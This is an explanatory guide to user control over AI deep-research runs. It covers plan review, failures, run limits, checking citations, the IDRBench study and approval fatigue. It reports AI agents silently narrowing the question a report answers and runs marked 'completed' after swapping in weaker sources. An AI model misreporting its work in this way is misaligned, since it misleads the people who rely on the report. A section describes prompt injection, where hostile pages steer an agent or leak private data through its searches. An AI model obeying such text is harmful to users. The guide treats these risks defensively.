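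The agent also builds on its early mistakes. Suppose that at minute 4 it accepts the advertised range of 300 km, and the town has ten routes of about 210 km (an invented figure). It concludes that one charge covers each route, so ten buses are enough, and works out the chargers, grid connection and lifetime cost for ten buses that charge only overnight. If the real winter range is 165 km, the town needs extra buses or daytime charging, and all of those figures are wrong. They are still consistent with each other, which makes the report more convincing to someone who did not watch the run.

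A bad source can also go unnoticed, because the officer is in the meeting and isn't looking at the sources. The final report may cite a page designed to rank well in searches alongside a transport agency's page, with both citations in the same format.

Absence costs most in a product that accepts corrections during a run, since elsewhere a user who stays can do little anyway.

Leaving also has an advantage, because waiting matters less when the user is doing something else. Google's app lets users run several research requests at once, up to a limit. Before a two-hour meeting, the officer could start one run on cost, one on emissions and one on winter range. Each would get a full set of searches instead of a third of one. The officer would have to reconcile three reports and use up three of the day's requests, but this is probably a better use of the two hours than a single run based on a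 guess about which interpretation matters.

### When a run breaks

Longer runs are more likely to hit a fault. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that, without safeguards, minor system failures can be catastrophic for agents because errors compound over many steps. Restarting a run is expensive and frustrates users, so Anthropic built its system to resume from where the error occurred. The system saves regular checkpoints of the agent's progress and retries failed operations.

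A software update can disrupt a run because Anthropic's agents may be at any stage of their work when engineers release it. Anthropic therefore keeps the old and new versions running side by side and gradually shifts traffic to the new one.

Anthropic also tells the agent when a tool is failing and lets it adapt, and reports that this works surprisingly well. This lets the run continue but may change what the report covers. If the agent can't open a transport agency's trial reports, it might use a news article about them instead. The job would then end with the status "completed", which means only that the agent produced a report.

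Google Cloud distinguishes soft timeouts from hard failures. In a soft timeout, the connection drops but the agent continues, and the program can reconnect and receive all past updates again. In a hard failure, an error ends the agent's session, and Google Cloud advises developers to refine the query before starting a new session. That makes sense if the query was too broad for the run to finish in time, but a query that failed because of a server fault may need no changes.

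Sometimes the whole service is down. Anthropic's *Research on claude.ai down* (2025) records an outage on 10 December 2025 that the company resolved 37 minutes after the first notice. Its *Elevated errors on Research on claude.ai* (2025) records a fault on 22 October that took nearly two hours to resolve after the company found the cause. An officer who started a run just before such a fault could return from the meeting to find no report.

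A job can also appear never to finish. The thread *Deep Research API (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025)* on Google's developer forum reports jobs that stay "in progress" indefinitely when the prompt is complex. According to a reply, there was no known issue of this kind, a complex test prompt had finished in about 4 minutes, and a job that reaches the 60-minute maximum should fail. The complaint is therefore unconfirmed, and some of the jobs may have just been slow.

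Developers should plan for a stuck job anyway, because Google's sample code doesn't. The basic sample program keeps checking until the status is "completed" or "failed", so it would wait forever for a job that never reached either. The samples for the plan step are worse. They wait for "completed" and never check for "failed", so a developer who copied one would leave the user waiting even after the run had failed. Setting a deadline in the developer's own program, such as 65 minutes, would fix both problems.

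### Limits that hold without the user

A run limit, set in advance, restricts what the agent may do. Software usually enforces it, whereas a line in the plan is text that the agent reads and may fail to follow.

| Limit | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Google's developer agent | The run should fail |
| 120 minutes | The same agent on Google Cloud | The run fails and the session is lost |
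| `max_tool_calls` | OpenAI's models for developers | The model returns a result within the set number of tool calls |
| Site list, with full-web search off | ChatGPT | The run stays within the listed sites |
| Read actions only | Connected apps in ChatGPT | The run can't change anything in the apps |

Google's time caps protect against runaway jobs, but they are a poor way to set a budget. A run that reaches its cap fails, and the agent is not told to write up what it has before that happens.

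OpenAI calls `max_tool_calls` the primary means of limiting cost and delay with its deep research models. Opening a page or looking for text within one counts as a tool call, just as a search does, so a cap of 40 might allow only 13 searches if the model opened one page after each and looked for a passage there. With a low cap, the agent could also run out of calls before it researches whatever it left until last, which in the officer's plan would be winter range. A developer who sets a low cap should therefore tell the model to research the deciding question first.

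OpenAI gives ChatGPT's deep research read-only access to connected apps, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. Deep research could misread the council's spreadsheet of routes, but it couldn't alter the spreadsheet or email the wrong conclusion to the mayor.

A scheduled research task in Cowork has more freedom because it can use the same connected tools as any other Cowork task. Since July 2026, Anthropic has offered tools that let Claude send email and update files in Microsoft 365 if an administrator enables them. A user who wants only a report should leave such tools disconnected or set them to "Always ask".

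### Hostile web pages and private files

An agent that reads the web may encounter prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate it. A page can contain instructions, sometimes invisible to a human visitor, that the model mistakes for part of its task. Anthropic's *Cowork* describes prompt injection as attempts to alter Claude's plans through content on the internet. Anthropic has built defences but considers agent safety unsolved, and it recommends that users take precautions.

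If the agent can read only public pages, the main danger is a distorted report. For example, a bus dealer might put text on its page to make the agent favour one model. Private files add the danger of a leak, because the agent holds confidential text while it sends queries to outside sites.

Read-only access doesn't remove that danger, because even a search sends the words of its query outside the system. OpenAI describes a case in which a hostile page causes a model to include a customer's details in its next search, which exposes them to the attacker.

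Even a person who is present can't approve these steps one by one in OpenAI's developer version. Its deep research models require approval to be off for outside data sources connected through MCP, a standard for linking models to tools. OpenAI reasons that human review adds less value because the permitted actions only search and fetch. That is fair for the risk of altering data, but it doesn't address what a query might reveal.

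OpenAI and Google both advise using files only from trusted sources, since an uploaded document can contain hidden instructions. Google also urges caution about letting an agent browse the web while it summarises sensitive internal data. OpenAI suggests that developers split the work into two runs, where the first searches the public web without access to private data and the second reads the private data with web search off. It also recommends logging what the agent sends out, using another model to block suspicious calls, and screening the links in a report before anyone opens them.

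An officer with confidential bids from bus suppliers could do something similar in the Gemini app. The first run would research the buses' winter range on the public web. The second, with Google Search deselected, would compare the bids with the first report. Hostile text might survive in the first report and distort the comparison, but the second run couldn't leak the bids through a web search. The town's route lengths are probably public already, so they don't need to be kept out of the first run.

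### Checking the report against the plan

When the officer returns from the meeting, they should open the approved plan before the report, because omissions are hard to notice in a text that looks complete. They can then note where the report answers each line of the plan and what evidence supports the answer.

Missing lines are easy to find this way. It is harder to spot silent narrowing, in which the report answers a smaller or easier question than the plan asked and doesn't disclose the change. These are constructed examples for the buses:

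| The plan asked for | The report gives | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Range recorded by operators | "Expected winter range" | A forecast may have replaced a measurement |
| Towns below −10 °C in January | "Cold-climate cities" | The temperature condition is gone |
| Costs over fifteen years | Costs over the battery's eight-year warranty | The replacement battery drops out |
| Experience of other towns | One large city's trial | A single case stands for many |

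Each phrase on the right would look reasonable to someone who hadn't just read the plan. The officer should check numbers, time spans, places and words such as "recorded" most carefully, because a small change there can reverse the recommendation. For example, if the town would need new batteries in year ten, an eight-year comparison could make electric buses look much cheaper than they are.

The activity history can then help explain a gap. ChatGPT's report view includes this history and a section on the sources used, and OpenAI's models for developers return a list of their searches and page visits. If the history contains no search for operators' records, the agent skipped the line. If it contains eight such searches in varied wording, the agent probably tried and found little. Another run is then unlikely to do much better, and the officer would do better to phone an operator in a colder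 town.

The officer can also check the history for faults. If the agent tried repeatedly to open the transport agency's site and then used a news article instead, the officer can download the agency's report and upload it to the next run.

### How many citations to check

A citation's link may be dead, or the page may not contain the claim. A more common concern is that the page contains the figure but under different conditions, such as a range measured in October. The officer should open the source, find the passage and compare its number, date and conditions with the sentence in the report.

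The officer should first check every claim the decision depends on, because if those are wrong, the accuracy of the rest hardly matters. For the buses, that means checking every citation for winter range and the largest cost items.

The officer can then number the remaining citations and check 20 picked by a random number generator to get an idea of the rest. Choosing by eye would bias the sample, because people tend to pick interesting claims or familiar sources.

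Suppose all 20 are sound. If a share *p* of the citations were bad, the chance of finding none in 20 random picks would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A clean sample of 20 therefore still allows an error rate of up to about 14%. This doesn't mean that 14% of the citations are likely to be bad. It means that at any higher rate, a clean sample would have been a piece of luck with less than a one in twenty chance. The same formula gives the other rows, with the time based on an assumed two minutes per citation:

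| Random citations checked, all sound | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 40 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | about 2 hours |

Finding no errors in five citations is therefore very weak evidence about a whole report, although people often stop there. Checking twenty takes 40 minutes, which is longer than most runs take to finish. That time is justified for a purchase worth millions, but for an idle question it makes more sense to check only the one or two claims that matter.

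The formula assumes a very long list of citations, so it somewhat overstates the possible error rate for a short one. The Anthropic agent in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* averaged about 53 citations per report. After checking 20 of 53 and finding no errors, the officer could conclude with the same confidence that at most 5 of the 53, or about 9%, are bad. The OpenAI agent averaged about 17, few enough for the officer to check them all.

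If one of the 20 sampled citations is bad, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 22%. The officer should also consider what kind of error it was. A dead link is a minor problem, but a manufacturer's figure attributed to an operator suggests that the agent ignored an instruction, so the officer should then check the other range figures too.

None of this detects an omission. Anthropic grades its research reports separately on citation accuracy, completeness and source quality. The comparison with the plan comes first because a report can have accurate citations and still be incomplete and poorly sourced.

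### A follow-up or a new run

A follow-up is enough when the research is sound and only the writing needs work, for example if the officer wants a passage explained, a table shortened or a summary for the council. Google lets developers ask for clarification, summaries or elaboration after the report without restarting the task. Its sample code sends the follow-up to an ordinary Gemini model instead of the research agent, so a more detailed answer may contain no new research. On Google Cloud, the agent didn't support follow-ups as of May 2026, so a developer would have to put the earlier findings into a new request.

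A follow-up may also fill in one missing line, if nothing else depends on it. For example, the officer can add a list of grants without changing the rest. The officer should explicitly ask for new searches and check the reply for new sources. If there are none, the model has probably just reworded what it already had.

A report needs a new run if an early error has spread through it. For example, if the agent sized the fleet using the advertised range, a follow-up might correct the range but leave the costs and the numbers of buses and chargers unchanged. The new request should state the correct figure or how to find it, and include any good sources from the first run. It should also clarify anything the agent guessed wrongly, such as whether the 210 km includes the trips to and from the depot.

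Several bad citations are also a reason to start again, preferably with a list of trusted sites. If the second report has the same problem, the officer should stop ordering runs and read the few documents that matter, using the two reports as a list of where to look.

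## Comparing the designs and choosing among them

No product documents a full version of every control the officer has used so far, and most tasks don't justify using them all. A good choice depends on which controls each product offers, how much each one improves the report, and whether people keep using it after the novelty wears off.

### The products side by side

Each row is based on the provider's own page as of the date shown, though the Perplexity row uses a copy of the page hosted outside its domain. "Documented" means the page describes the control as part of an ordinary run. "Optional" means the user or developer has to add it, and "off by default" means a setting exists but starts switched off. "Not documented" means the page doesn't describe the control, though the product may still have it. The last column covers any way to check or rework the report.

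| | Clarifying question | Plan review | Correction during the run | Limits for an absent user | Finished report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consumer apps* | | | | | |
| ChatGPT (27 Nov 2026) | Documented | Documented | Documented | Optional: site list | Documented |
| Gemini (16 Jan 2026) | Not documented | Documented | Not documented | Optional: choice of sources | Documented |
| Perplexity (14 Jun 2026) | Documented for broad queries | Not documented | Documented, effect unclear | Not documented | Documented |
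| Claude (2 Jun 2026) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Documented |
| *Developer interfaces* | | | | | |
| OpenAI (25 Aug 2026) | Optional: developer builds it | Not documented | Not documented | Optional: cap on tool calls | Documented |
| Google (1 Nov 2026) | Not documented | Off by default | Not documented | Documented: 60-minute cap | Documented |

ChatGPT is the only product with an entry in every column, but the number of entries is a poor basis for choosing. An officer who reads plans slowly may find Gemini's plan step more useful, because it appears to wait for approval, than ChatGPT's if the 60-second countdown still applies.

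Developers using OpenAI's API have less chance to correct a run than ChatGPT users do, but they get a better record of it. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* describes access to every intermediate step, including the model's reasoning summaries, its searches and any code it ran. Perplexity also has a developer interface, and *Submit a Deep Research Request to Perplexity*, a page for the third-party programming library tidyllm, lists filters by site, language and date, and a background mode that is off by default.

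The gaps in the third column are unusual among AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, counts only five that users can't easily steer after sending a query. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, although stopping a research run is much less useful than redirecting it.

### IDRBench and the value of asking

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, ran the same research agents with and without the chance to ask questions. (This is a different Feng from the one behind Cocoa.) Every agent worked inside the same open-source pipeline, which has three stages:

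1. **Planning.** A planner turns the request into a research brief.
2. **Research loop.** A supervisor splits the brief into topics, assigns them to as many as three researchers at a time, and reviews what they return, for up to six rounds.
3. **Generation.** A reporter writes up the findings.

In the interactive version, the agent could ask the user for clarification once during planning, up to three times during the research loop and once before writing, with one or two questions each time. Before each of these turns, the model had to decide whether the answer would be worth the interruption.

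The 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, came from DeepResearch Bench. Feng and colleagues had a model shorten each request by 10 to 90 per cent, which left details to ask about. For example, a request for the power level, signature techniques and fate of every significant character in the Japanese comic *Saint Seiya* became a request for an overview of the armour classes and their representative characters.

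Each task kept the original request's report as its target. GPT-5.1 played the user, with the target report in its prompt. It was instructed to guide the agent towards a report as similar as possible to the target, in answers of under 50 words, without mentioning that the target existed.

The alignment score averages five measures of how close the new report comes to the target. One compares the two reports as wholes. Software converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes

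similarity = (1 + cos) / 2,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Three more measures apply the same formula to sentences, paragraphs and chunks of 300 tokens. A passage counts as matched if its similarity to some passage in the other report is at least 0.8, which means a cosine of at least 0.6. The score combines the share of the target that the new report matches with the share of the new report that matches the target. For the fifth measure, GPT-4.1 rates how well each report covers 8 to 20 aspects of the original request. None of the five checks whether a claim is true or a citation sound.

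Feng and colleagues measured the cost of interaction in turns and tokens, and also estimated the price of each report:

| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Gain | Turns used, of 5 | Tasks that got worse, of 100 | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 24 | $0.47 → $0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 21 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
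| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 18 | $0.99 → $2.22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 16 | $0.19 → $0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6 | $0.02 → $0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 31 | $0.14 → $0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 23 | $0.15 → $0.19 |

Every model improved on all five measures, by 6.4 points on average. Asking more often didn't reliably help more. Grok gained 8 points from about one turn, while Gemini gained 6.4 from more than three.

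In about 20% of cases, the interactive report scored more than half a point lower. Bad questions may explain some of these drops, but agents' results also vary between runs of the same task, so some of the drops and some of the individual gains are probably due to chance. The study's confidence interval for the average gain, 5.1 to 7.8 points, doesn't account for that variation.

The most useful result for a product designer is about timing. On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues allowed questions at only one stage. The figures are gains over asking nothing:

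| Questions allowed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only (1 turn) | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Research loop only (up to 3 turns) | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Before writing only (1 turn) | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| All stages | 4.7 | 9.7 |

One turn with the user before the search helped more than up to three turns during it. This isn't conclusive, because only two models were tested, but it suggests that a provider that can build only one of these controls should choose questions at the start.

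### What a simulated user can't show

GPT-5.1 played the user and was very accommodating. Its prompt includes an example exchange in which the agent asks the wrong question but still learns what the user wants. The agent asks whether to focus on upfront infrastructure costs or the total cost of ownership, and the recommended reply is that cost isn't the main focus and the user wants a practical comparison of ways to speed up computation.

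A council officer asked "Purchase price or lifetime cost?" will probably just choose one, whereas IDRBench's simulated user would bring up winter range unprompted. IDRBench therefore can't show how damaging a poor question would be with a real person, and may make such questions look harmless.

The simulated user, like the one in IntentRL, never tires. It also replies at once and can't give the agent guidance that is wrong by the benchmark's standard. A real officer, however, might be in a meeting for all three turns of the research loop, or might tell the agent to ignore the grid connection.

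Real people also change their minds as they learn about a subject. The officer might care only about cost until an early finding shows how much range a bus loses in January. A user who already has the finished report has nothing left to learn, so the benchmark may understate the value of asking questions mid-run.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user was leaking the target report. A model classed only about 2% of the answers as containing findings, and giving the simulated user a summary of 10 to 20% of the target's length made little difference to the scores. These results make copying an unlikely explanation for the gains, but they don't show that the simulated user behaves like an officer.

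Two people also answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.3 without questions, 76.8 with human answers and 78.4 with simulated ones, so human answers produced roughly three-quarters of the gain from simulated answers. This is encouraging, but ten tasks is very few, and the score still measured closeness to a fixed report, not whether either person was satisfied.

Other direct comparisons are scarce. IntentRL also found that questions help, but it too used simulated users and tasks from DeepResearch Bench, so the two studies share much the same weaknesses. Feng and colleagues point to STEER, a 2026 system by Ai and colleagues that adapts the timing of its pauses and models the user's persona as it works, and to a 2025 framework by Yun and Jang for browsing with iterative feedback. Feng and colleagues argue that neither provides a common way to compare existing agents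 with and without interaction.

### How people use approval over time

The best data on how often users skip manual approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, not a research product. Anthropic studied its use in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

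Experienced users also interrupted more, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and intervening when it goes wrong. Over three months, the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45, according to CFA UK's repost of the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

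Part of the rise in automatic approval may have come from users taking time to change a setting, since Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reproduced by The Greek Courier, includes this caveat. People who trusted the tool from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

Letting the agent run and stepping in when needed only works in a product that accepts corrections, as ChatGPT does.

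Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't alarming in itself. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor replace one request with one for a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

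The drop is too steep to dismiss easily, even though Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check and the testers weren't risking their own code.

Some independent evidence, also from software work, points in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. These details come from a blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), and need checking against the study. Reviewers may also have approved more because the code got better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, their trust in the agent, time and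 fatigue.

A user who approves one research plan per run would need 50 runs to see as many approval requests as some testers saw in one session. Approval fatigue is therefore a weak objection to plan review for an officer who orders one report a month. It is a much stronger objection for an analyst who orders ten a day, and for any product that asks permission for each search.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is harder to apply to deep research. When Google's team tested its research plans, nobody edited them at first. The difference probably arises because programmers usually know the code a plan will change, whereas people often request research because they don't know the subject. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

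Organisations that rely on approval can test whether reviewers really check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than company policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and occasionally showing them one with a deliberate error, which the system blocks before it can do harm. A research team could test plan approval the same way, for example by removing the most important line from a plan and seeing whether the approver notices.

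### Trained autonomy and mixed initiative

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led OpenAI's deep research product, made a serious argument for autonomy in early 2025 in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. The common way to build an agent was to draw a graph of steps and use a language model at some of them. Tobin had tried this at a startup and found that it produced a prototype quickly but broke down in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made poor choices at those steps because nobody had trained them for those decisions.

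OpenAI trained one model on whole browsing tasks and let it learn its own strategies. Tobin argued that "you get what you optimize for", so it's better to optimise the final result than to combine parts trained for something else. Fulford added that research involves steps no one could predict beforehand. Anthropic similarly argues that research is path-dependent, meaning that each step depends on what earlier steps found.

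This is an argument against scripts written by developers, and it has little bearing on whether users should have a say. Fulford and Tobin recommended a detailed request, and their product asked clarifying questions. They also made two exceptions. Fulford thought a scripted design made sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin wanted people to write hard rules, such as keeping the model away from a particular database, in ordinary code.

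The other tradition goes back to a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the lead. Horvitz's example was an assistant that read an email and could offer to schedule the meeting it mentioned. The assistant had to decide whether to act, ask or leave the user alone.

In simplified form, let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *B* the benefit if they do, and *C* the cost if they don't. Acting beats doing nothing when

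*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should be at least 75% sure before it acts. Asking the user is worthwhile in a range around that threshold, where the system is too unsure to act but its guess is too likely to be right to ignore. The range narrows when the user is busy, because an interruption is then more disruptive.

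When a research agent is unsure what the user meant and nobody is available to ask, it can cover several readings of the request and say that it has done so. This is its equivalent of doing nothing, which isn't a sensible option when the user has asked for a report.

An autonomy advocate could reply that this calculation needs a reliable *p*, which agents may not have. In IDRBench, all seven models got the same instruction to weigh the benefit of a question against the burden of interrupting, yet they used between 1.1 and 4.6 of their five turns. The instruction encouraged asking, since it included the line "a well-targeted question often saves more effort than it costs". The advocate could add that people click through requests, and that the gain from asking may shrink as models improve, since Llama gained 11 points and GPT-5.1 only 3.4.

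The last of these is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same without questions, but Claude's gain from asking them was about 1.5 times GPT-5.1's. Weaker models also had more room to improve. A better model will need less help with the search, but it still can't look up a preference that only the officer knows.

Horvitz's side can also use Tobin's rule to support its case. If you get what you optimise for, a model trained on tasks with a fixed standard of success will learn to meet that standard, which may not be the officer's. Training models to ask, as IntentRL did, may solve this. In that case the two positions are compatible, and asking becomes one of the strategies the model learns.

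*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) raises a broader concern that as agents do more without input, users have fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. This applies less to research than to most agent work, because a search changes little and the main effect comes when someone acts on the report. I expect an agent that proceeds when it should have asked to do considerably less harm in a read-only research run than in a tool that edits files, provided that somebody checks the report before acting on it.

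It is sensible to leave facts to the agent and preferences to the user. For example, the agent should work out which towns publish winter range data, but only the officer can say whether the council would accept keeping ten diesel buses.

Preferences are hardest to handle when nobody could have asked about them beforehand. For example, the agent might find that fuel-burning heaters would preserve a bus's range but produce some exhaust, which the council may or may not accept. If the officer is at the keyboard, the agent should ask. Otherwise, it should finish the report with both options and put the choice near the top.

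### Choosing for three tasks

The following procedure takes a minute or two:

1. Estimate what a wrong answer would cost. If it's only a few minutes, write a good request and skip most of the rest.
2. Write down anything relevant that only you know, and put it in the request. This works in every product.
3. Decide when you will be available. Replace any control that needs you at another time with a limit or a default.
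4. Save time for the finished report in proportion to the cost in step 1.

Suppose someone wants a quick comparison of dehumidifiers under £200 for a damp basement bedroom. If they buy the wrong one, they will have to return it. The request should give the budget and room size, say that the machine will run at night, and ask for noise levels measured by independent reviewers.

Any question the product asks is worth answering because it takes seconds. The buyer can glance at the plan but shouldn't edit it unless it leaves out noise, and there is no point in watching the run. Afterwards, the buyer only needs to check the recommended model's current price and measured noise. Ordinary web search may be enough, and OpenAI recommends search or standard chat when time is critical.

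A mistake in the bus report for the council vote could cost millions, so the officer should use all five points of control. Based on the documentation, ChatGPT is the natural choice, as long as the officer writes down the deciding facts before the plan appears. Gemini is a reasonable alternative if the officer takes more care over the plan, because Google doesn't document a way to correct the run after it starts.

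The officer should put most of their effort into checking the finished report. With two hours, they might spend 15 minutes on the request, any clarifying question and the plan, five in total on two checks of the run, and the other 100 comparing the report with the plan and checking citations, starting with every source for winter range. I would skip step-by-step supervision and cosmetic edits to the plan, because both take attention away from checking citations.

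Before leaving the run unattended, the officer should give the agent only the private files the research needs. The instructions should tell the agent to present the options for any decision that belongs to the council, instead of picking one.

**A weekly unattended briefing.** Suppose the council's transport team wants a briefing at 6 a.m. every Monday on recalls and battery fires involving electric buses. Nobody will be awake to answer questions, approve a plan or correct the research while it runs, so the team should settle the questions and the plan when it sets up the task. After a trial run and any corrections, it should turn off any step that waits for a person. In Google's developer interface, that means leaving plan review off.

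When no one is available to approve a plan or answer questions, the team has to control the run mainly through limits set in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a design in which users set rules for what an agent may spend, send, delete or read, and mark each rule "allow", "ask" or "never". In a 6 a.m. run, an "ask" rule either stalls the job or leaves a gap in it, so the team should mark every rule "allow" or "never". A briefing needs permission to read a few named sources and save its report, and very little else.

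If the interface has a date filter, using it keeps old stories out. A ten-day window is safer than a seven-day one because some pages appear late in search results, and an occasional repeat is better than a missed recall. The team should also have the agent say so when it finds nothing new.

Fifty similar briefings a year are easy to skim, so a thorough check once a month will probably catch more than a quick look every Monday. The monthly check should test for omissions. The team can keep a list of recalls it heard about from manufacturers or other operators and look for each one in the briefings. Even if the first ten are all there, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula as for citations, so the list is worth keeping for longer than a month or two.
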